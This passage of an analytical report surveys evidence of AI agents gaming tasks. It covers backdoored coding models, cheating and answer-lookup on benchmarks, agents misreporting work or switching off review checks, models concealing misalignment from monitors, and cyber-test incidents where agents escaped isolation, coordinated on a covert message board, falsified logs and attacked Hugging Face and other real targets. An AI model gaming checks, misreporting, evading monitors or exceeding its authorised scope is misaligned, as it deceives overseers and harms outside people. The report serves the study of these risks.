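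Others have planted more selective behaviour. Antipov also describes a model that leaked data through an email tool when it worked on drug development. David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built the model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used an adapter to backdoor five open-weight models with different architectures. These models inserted malicious code only in particular codebases and otherwise behaved normally.

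*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning to companies that Microsoft published in November 2026, discusses how poisoned datasets and published models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of its five named authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so it does not independently confirm that research.

None of these success rates is the probability that an agent will attack its user. Suppose that a tampered model handles one in 10,000 of all agent tasks and meets its trigger in one in 1,000 of those. If the payload then appears 95% of the time, the chance per task is

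0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 1 in 10.5 million.

Halving the success rate would only halve this figure. The other two numbers are invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. They depend on how many people use the model and where the attacker can place the trigger, which the experiments do not measure. An average over all tasks is also a poor estimate of the risk to a chosen victim. If the attacker knows that a company uses the model and can send the company a document containing the trigger, the company's risk may be close to the success rate.

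Sources disagree about how likely people are to adopt a tampered model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that companies are taking a serious risk because they lack tools that reliably detect tampering in open-weight models. (Semgrep is a security company that employs Paxton-Fear as an advocate.) flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a different hash (a short code computed from the file's contents), so users who check that they have the developer's original release are unaffected.

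That reply is right about someone who secretly alters a copy of a well-known model. Checking the hash offers less protection to people who deliberately choose a modified version because it seems better suited to their work, which is how the backdoored models for coders and livestreamers were meant to appear. A matching hash confirms that they have the file its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it honestly. It also doesn't help if the original developer unknowingly trained on poisoned recordings.

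## Gaming observed in released agents

Unlike a dormant backdoor, gaming leaves evidence in ordinary records of agents working on tasks that were not designed to test for cheating. Evaluators keep logs of their test runs, and some developers publish their conversations with agents that helped them write software.

Most of the work people give to agents has no score, so it is harder to define what counts as gaming it than it is for a test. The published conversations come from real work, but they often don't show why the agent acted as it did.

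### Gaming in evaluators' own tests

METR gives agents long software and research tasks to estimate what they can do, and by 2025 gaming was already interfering with these estimates. METR also tested how different instructions affected the rate of gaming. The rates, which Rogero reproduces, are all multiples of 5%, so each could come from as few as 20 runs. In that case, the difference between 80% with a plain request not to cheat and 70% with the most effective wordings would be two runs, which is weak evidence that one wording works better than another.

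In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of agents working on 403 tasks. To find gaming, METR searched its existing runs for suspicious scores and for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and used a language model to sort some of the records. People then read every suspected case and confirmed 103 runs in which an agent had gamed its task without being prompted to. One agent had to speed up a script that trained a model. It skipped the training and presented the original model as the result.

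The 103 confirmed cases of gaming in 10,919 runs do not give an exploit rate, because the search favoured tasks on which odd scores stand out and METR had told the agents to misbehave in 1,505 of the runs. METR also presumed another 8,229 harmless, though nobody had fully checked them. It expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would mean roughly 490 runs with some kind of unwanted behaviour.

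METR also used the collection to test automated monitors. The best caught 80–90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. If gaming is rare, many flags will still be false alarms. For example, if agents game 1% of 10,000 runs, a monitor that catches 85% of these will flag 85 gamed runs and 495 harmless ones, so about one flag in seven will be correct.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered newer models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogero recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, using various elaborate methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. This figure includes any failed efforts to game the tasks and comes from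 an early version of one benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would game other work.

### A model too prone to cheating to measure

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026 and detected cheating by it more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

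METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

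| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails the other two. Its success rate is 20% if the six count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. None of these figures measures what the evaluator wants to know, which is how many of the six the agent could have solved honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs also removes data on the tasks the agent cheats on most. For Sol, this left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

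METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Gaming can therefore weaken a safety assessment even if it does no damage during the test.

METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The approval process is unlikely to have exaggerated the cheating. OpenAI also acknowledged it in the system card, the safety document published with the model, which R&D World quotes as describing "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

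### Looking up the answer

Some agents find the answers to a test online. BrowseComp uses 1,266 tasks to test how well an agent can find obscure information on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that when Anthropic ran the model on BrowseComp, it began to suspect that one question came from a test after hundreds of failed searches. The model checked the question against known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answers and wrote a program to decode them.

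The agent decoded the answers in two tasks and tried but failed in 16 others. It confirmed one decoded answer with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly. Anthropic did not classify this as a security problem because it had placed no restrictions on the search. It still counts as specification gaming, since the benchmark's answers were encrypted and agents clearly weren't meant to look them up.

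These cases barely affected the model's score. When several agents worked together, Anthropic flagged 11 of their answers, 0.87% of the total, as reached in unintended ways. Only two runs had decoded the answer key, so at least nine of the 11 answers must have come from elsewhere, presumably from leaks on the web. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 tasks, the agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a similar correction, which lowered the score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

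Leaked answers had a much larger effect on coding benchmarks built from old bugs, because the original fixes are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells coding agents. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. It saw each problem and everything Claude did, but not whether the solution passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known fix rather than working one out.

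In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history. In one run on a related benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a bug with a program already installed on the test machine, but the installed version already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that the bug had already been fixed, which made it more inclined to search for the fix.

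Cursor then removed the project history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell by 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of the original successes used a retrieved repair, they account for about 55 points of the original score. The agent therefore probably solved about three quarters of those tasks without the repair, assuming the restrictions did not affect the other tasks. Like the agents in the experiments that took an easy shortcut early, Opus 4.8 often looked up answers it didn't need.

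Jain also gives scores for SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bugs from projects in several programming languages. The table shows a selection, with the effort setting in brackets.

| Model | Usual environment | Restricted environment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
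| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |

Opus 4.8 appears to be 14.8 points better than Opus 4.6 in the usual environment but only 6.0 points better in the restricted one, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access to the answers. The OpenAI models show no such increase from one version to the next. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from this access, even though it tried to game MirrorCode in most of its attempts.

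Cursor has a commercial interest in how people compare coding agents, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and a company has little reason to invent that result. Other researchers also found a large effect. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark from three Chinese institutions, on which one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points.

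The size of the gap is an imperfect measure of gaming, because an agent without internet access also loses documentation it could have used honestly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If some of those reject valid solutions, an agent might need the original repair to pass, and an honest agent would lose points despite solving the task. Jain adds that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

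Cursor's audit shows that agents often look up answers when they can, but it doesn't show that they would deceive customers, who might be happy to get an existing fix.

### Four failures that can look alike

Records of real work contain many failures that have nothing to do with gaming. Suppose again that a developer asks an agent to make three failing tests pass, and that the agent reports success although the program is still broken. There are several possible explanations:

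- **Gaming:** the agent deleted a test or wrote code that recognises the test inputs.
- **Error:** it tried to repair the program and misread the results.
- **Overconfidence:** it made a sensible change and announced success without running the tests.
- **Excess zeal:** it repaired the tests, then rewrote another part of the program that nobody had asked it to touch, and broke it.

An agent may pass every test without cheating and still do damage by going beyond what the user intended. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to overreach in this way in coding tasks, for example by taking actions the user had not asked for, although it did so rarely.

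The remedy depends on the type of failure. Better tests help against gaming and error, requiring proof of each test run helps against overconfidence, and narrower permissions help against excess zeal. Two large studies of real sessions measured combinations of these failures, so neither produced a rate for exploits alone.

### Sessions in which developers objected

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted an episode as misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Each case therefore has some evidence from the developer, and identifying it doesn't require guessing the agent's motives.

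GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass rejected almost half of them, mostly because the developer had not actually objected or because the claim depended on something missing from the record. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes by type, and its labels matched the human experts' labels 84% of the time.

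The table lists the types with one example of each. An episode can fall under several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column compares the types with the four kinds of failure above, which Tang and colleagues did not use.

| Type | Share of episodes | Example | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Repeatedly changed a login system in ways that threatened to delete its users | Could be any of the four |
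| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling for a developer who wanted separate pages | Error |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete, but it crashed on first use | Overconfidence, sometimes gaming |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year | Error |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for a fault in the code | Error |
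| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the shape of a presentation when asked only to explain it | Excess zeal |
| Issued a faulty command | 2.9% | Used syntax that the command line did not accept | Error |

Misreporting, the type most likely to include gaming, accounts for about 3,600 episodes. In nearly half of these, the cause could not be determined from the record. An agent that says a feature works when it doesn't may have exploited a weak test, or may never have tested the feature.

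In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to undo, such as a rewritten project history or deleted unsaved work. Tang and colleagues caution against concluding that agents are safe, because developers were often there to stop them. Of the problems whose resolution was recorded, the agent fixed 91.5% after an objection and only 3.0% without one.

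The method probably misses much of the gaming that matters most, because it depends on developers noticing a problem and complaining. A developer who sees that an agent has changed the wrong slide will complain, but may not realise that a program merely recognises its test inputs. The better an agent is at disguising a shortcut, the less likely the episode is to appear in the data. The method also misses problems that developers noticed but silently worked around, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

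The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share does not show that agents misreported their work more often. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and apparent completion, while honesty and obedience to constraints are harder to measure. This explanation fits the theory of proxies, but the models, tools and kinds of work also changed over this period.

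### Sessions judged by a language model

Rogero also cites *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026), by the research lab Transluce. Transluce had a language model compare what the agent said and did with the evidence in the record. This method did not require an objection from the user, so it could find cases that the user had missed.

The study covered 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own work. It looked for overselling, which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent had not run them. It also looked for monitor evasion, which means weakening or avoiding a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

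Transluce used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Claude Fable expanded short descriptions and examples of each behaviour into detailed judging instructions, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote where necessary. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set that people had labelled. For every case the judge marked as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then decide whether to overturn the verdict.

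The extra check matters because severe cases are rare. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions as severe, it would produce about 100 false cases per 10,000 sessions. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, or 190 and 180 cases per 10,000. False cases could therefore account for more than half of the cases in either category.

In one severe case of overselling, an agent was supposed to ask the user questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and recorded it as the user's decision. The user later asked where the answers had come from. In a severe case of monitor evasion, an agent could not add its code to the main version of a project without a reviewer's approval. It switched off the requirement,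 added the code and switched the requirement back on.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. If this user contributed only a small part of the sessions, the rate for everyone else would be about 1%. The user's projects had unusually explicit rules about review, which gave agents more rules to break. Many other sessions counted in the total had no check that an agent could evade. The overall rate may therefore be too high for a typical user and too low for projects with strict checks.

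Monitor evasion only partly overlaps with gaming. An agent that weakens a failing test to make it pass is gaming the test, but one that skips a review because the change seems too small to need it may just be in a hurry. Transluce found that agents often gave reasons like this, describing a skipped check as pragmatic or assuming that a failing test was unrelated to their work. The judge counts both kinds of behavior as monitor evasion, even if the agent tells the user what it did.

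Overselling also mixes invented results with claims that go slightly beyond the evidence. The rules for severe cases exclude honest mistakes, so the 1.8% should contain little ordinary error. It could still contain overconfidence, because inventing a result with no basis counts as severe even without evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Tang and colleagues also took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat. Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they annotated in that collection, so Transluce's rates mostly describe one developer's models. The users also chose to make their sessions public, and agents may behave differently in private company projects.

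Even at a rate near 2%, a team that ran 500 similar sessions a week would see about ten severe cases of each behaviour. It is unknown how many of these would be gaming in the strict sense, which is possible only when the agent has something to game.

### Whether newer models game less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra also did better on a test designed to measure whether agents stay within their assigned task when it is difficult or impossible, failing 0.0% of the time compared with 48.2% for Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

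The tasks in the simulation came from real work, so the first result reflects ordinary use more closely than most benchmark results do. But OpenAI ran both the simulation and the flagging, and the flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, not just gaming.

A drop in flags could also mean that a model hides its behaviour better. In its evaluation of Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

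OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but warns that an absence of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable.

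Reading an agent's reasoning may help less in detecting gaming than in detecting other kinds of misbehaviour. In METR's MALT collection, monitors that could read an agent's reasoning were little better at detecting gaming than monitors that could not. METR suspects this is because an attempted exploit has to appear in the agent's code or other output. An agent that deliberately underperforms may leave no such trace. The MALT examples are fairly obvious, though, and a more capable model might write an exploit that looks like ordinary code.

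### How goblins entered the training data

A habit that starts with a flawed reward can also spread beyond the situation where developers rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. Both words appeared in odd metaphors, and the habit grew stronger in later models.

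OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The cause was a reward OpenAI had designed to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward was a proxy for playful writing, and the model had learned an easy way to raise it. This fits the definition of reward hacking, although there is no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

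OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company also describes a feedback loop in which training rewards answers that mention goblins, so the model writes more of them. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

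GPT-5.5 never had the nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The fine-tuning data is a plausible cause, but OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the faulty reward, so the reward may have contributed directly. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the creature examples and one without, would separate the causes.

If the data was responsible, the habit spread through examples that taught a later model something its developers did not want, much as in data poisoning but without an attacker. Gaming could spread the same way if developers train a new agent on recordings of an older agent's work and keep every recording that passed its tests. The new agent would then learn from any exploits that had wrongly passed the tests as if they were good work.

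Gamed solutions would be harder to remove from training data than mentions of goblins, because a developer would have no list of words to search for and would have to work out which of the passing programs were genuine. With the goblins, OpenAI could search its training data for the names of creatures, filter them out and withdraw the reward. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026).

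## Incidents in which agents under test attacked outside systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations or people. The tests asked the agents to break into something, so an attack on an outsider could have several causes. An agent is gaming its task if it knows a target is off limits but attacks it anyway to get a passing score, whereas an agent that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise has misread the task's scope. Weak isolation can let either kind of agent reach outsiders, so it doesn't explain why an agent attacked them.

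The agent's instructions and anything it wrote when it saw signs that a target was real can help distinguish between these explanations. Rerunning the test with different information about the target provides better evidence.

### Early misuse of OpenAI's systems

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous cyber work) to measure the models' full ability.

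The agents had started misusing OpenAI's own systems two months earlier, in training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a task on 8 May that required files the agent could not get without internet access. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal store from which agents install software packages. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking others to upload a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

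On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. An alert the next day led staff to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued until their activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the message board was.

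OpenAI had also kept training one of the models, an internal research model designed to be highly persistent, while its agents could use the message board and reach the internet. It stopped all training related to that model only on 25 July. Some of that training had rewarded the behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read, and it received a reward after breaking into the place that held the original and copying it. OpenAI's later review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that in one of those runs agents also probed the surrounding systems more often.

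### From cheating to an attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board in the rebuilt store. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

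Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a scorer to check their transcripts, the records of what they had done, for how they obtained the flags. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting them.

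Instead, the agents looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. They tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, falsify the record of their actions, and interfere with the grader. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might show the rest how the scorer worked.

This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day, agents exploited flaws in the company's systems and began running commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% took part.

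OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets, copied four private code repositories, and took internal credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets that appeared to be related to benchmarks, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents also used four accounts on other online services, one of them as a relay.

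Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about a separate attack in which agents had gained administrator control of part of its own research infrastructure.

### What OpenAI's agents were looking for

In its July statement, OpenAI said the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that seeking information about the scorer was a more common motive. They had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack, allowing more than one reason per agent.

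| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents attacked mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. These figures are rough, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Both motives fit specification gaming, but the difference affects the remedy, because removing the answers from Hugging Face would not have removed the more common reason for attacking it.

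There is strong evidence that the agents did not misunderstand the scope of their task. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one target and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found none in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

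Impossible tasks made the behaviour more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. This fits the earlier experiments in which agents gamed more when honest work was harder.

The case is less clear for agents that joined because another agent assigned them work. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. This resembles prompt injection, except that the messages came from other agents in the same test rather than an outside attacker.

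OpenAI and the investigators also appear to disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a grader would have used the same kind of record. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests.

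The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators beforehand, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. The investigators could not run the internal model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so the investigators' account may be too charitable.

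### Anthropic's three incidents

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In each incident, Claude had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Claude was told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left a connection open.

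| Model | What led it outside | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fictional setup instructions named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
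| An internal research model | It could not reach the fictional target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. When Anthropic contacted the organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed the attacks.

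Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had instructions to attack, no limits on where to look, and a false assurance that nothing it found was real. The internal model's run fits this explanation best, because the model stopped once it identified what it was attacking.

Mythos 5's case is harder to judge. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the genuine security certificates. It needed an email account to publish the package, which led it to look for a phone number and then for money to pay for one. It may have sincerely believed that the internet was fake, but that belief also allowed it to continue.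 Anthropic says the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

The evidence that the model misread the scope of its test is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and that in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic gives that assumption as the reason the model continued whenever it recognised a real system. If only two runs contain this reasoning, the other two need a different explanation, and specification gaming is one possibility.

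Anthropic acknowledges that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models. The figure of six runs out of 141,006 is also not the rate at which Claude attacks outsiders when it can, because the total includes every run in which it might have obtained internet access. Anthropic later searched a much larger collection of transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. By then Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and the search found no others as severe.

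### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so it had no isolation failure of this kind. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they could do if misused. The agents had to solve two cybersecurity challenges. According to Out-Law, AISI had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online.

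The incident ran from 25 to 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended the tests. AISI says that the attempts failed and that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody was harmed (quoted in Willison, 2026).

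AISI's October 2026 analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, tested whether a misread scope could explain the attacks. The agent had an open connection and no list of prohibited actions, so it might have treated anything it could reach as a permitted target. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When AISI asked separately about such an attack, the model often described it as harmful.

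This is better evidence than a model's written reasoning, because the researchers changed what they told the model and watched what it did. If ignorance had caused the attacks, the information should have reduced them. However, the model may not have treated the information as true. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 had explained away genuine signs that it was on the internet, and it could dismiss a sentence in a prompt as part of the fiction too. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

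The replay also weakens Anthropic's explanation of the malicious package, which Mythos 5 had published. Anthropic attributed that attack largely to the model's false belief about its environment, but Mythos 5 attacked just as often in AISI's scenario when the prompt corrected that belief. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that the model would have published the package knowingly.

Anthropic's October review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a harsher judgement than Anthropic had made about its own tests in July. A missing rule could explain why the agent contacted a stranger's project, but it doesn't explain well why the agent invented people to pressure the stranger. Gaming explains that part better, since the agent was trying to complete its challenge in a way the testers would not have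 accepted.

### Whether a test that harms outsiders counts as deployment

A developer could argue that these incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Few customers ask for help breaking into software, and even fewer run tens of thousands of agents for days on tasks that may be impossible. AISI said its test conditions did not reflect how people use Mythos 5 commercially, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

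OpenAI has some experimental support for this argument. After the incident, it measured how often models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness that customers get with Codex cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer it offers to Codex customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

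The missing classifiers are a less convincing difference. They would probably have prevented the attacks, but mainly by blocking all hacking, including the hacking that the test required, so they offer little reassurance about an agent that exceeds its authority during work they allow. Mythos 5's customers do not have the classifiers either. Anthropic offers the model by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews reports that it ships without the filters built into the generally available version.

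The models had also been through at least some of the safety training meant to prevent this behaviour. All three Anthropic models had received safety training, and neither OpenAI model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with any request.

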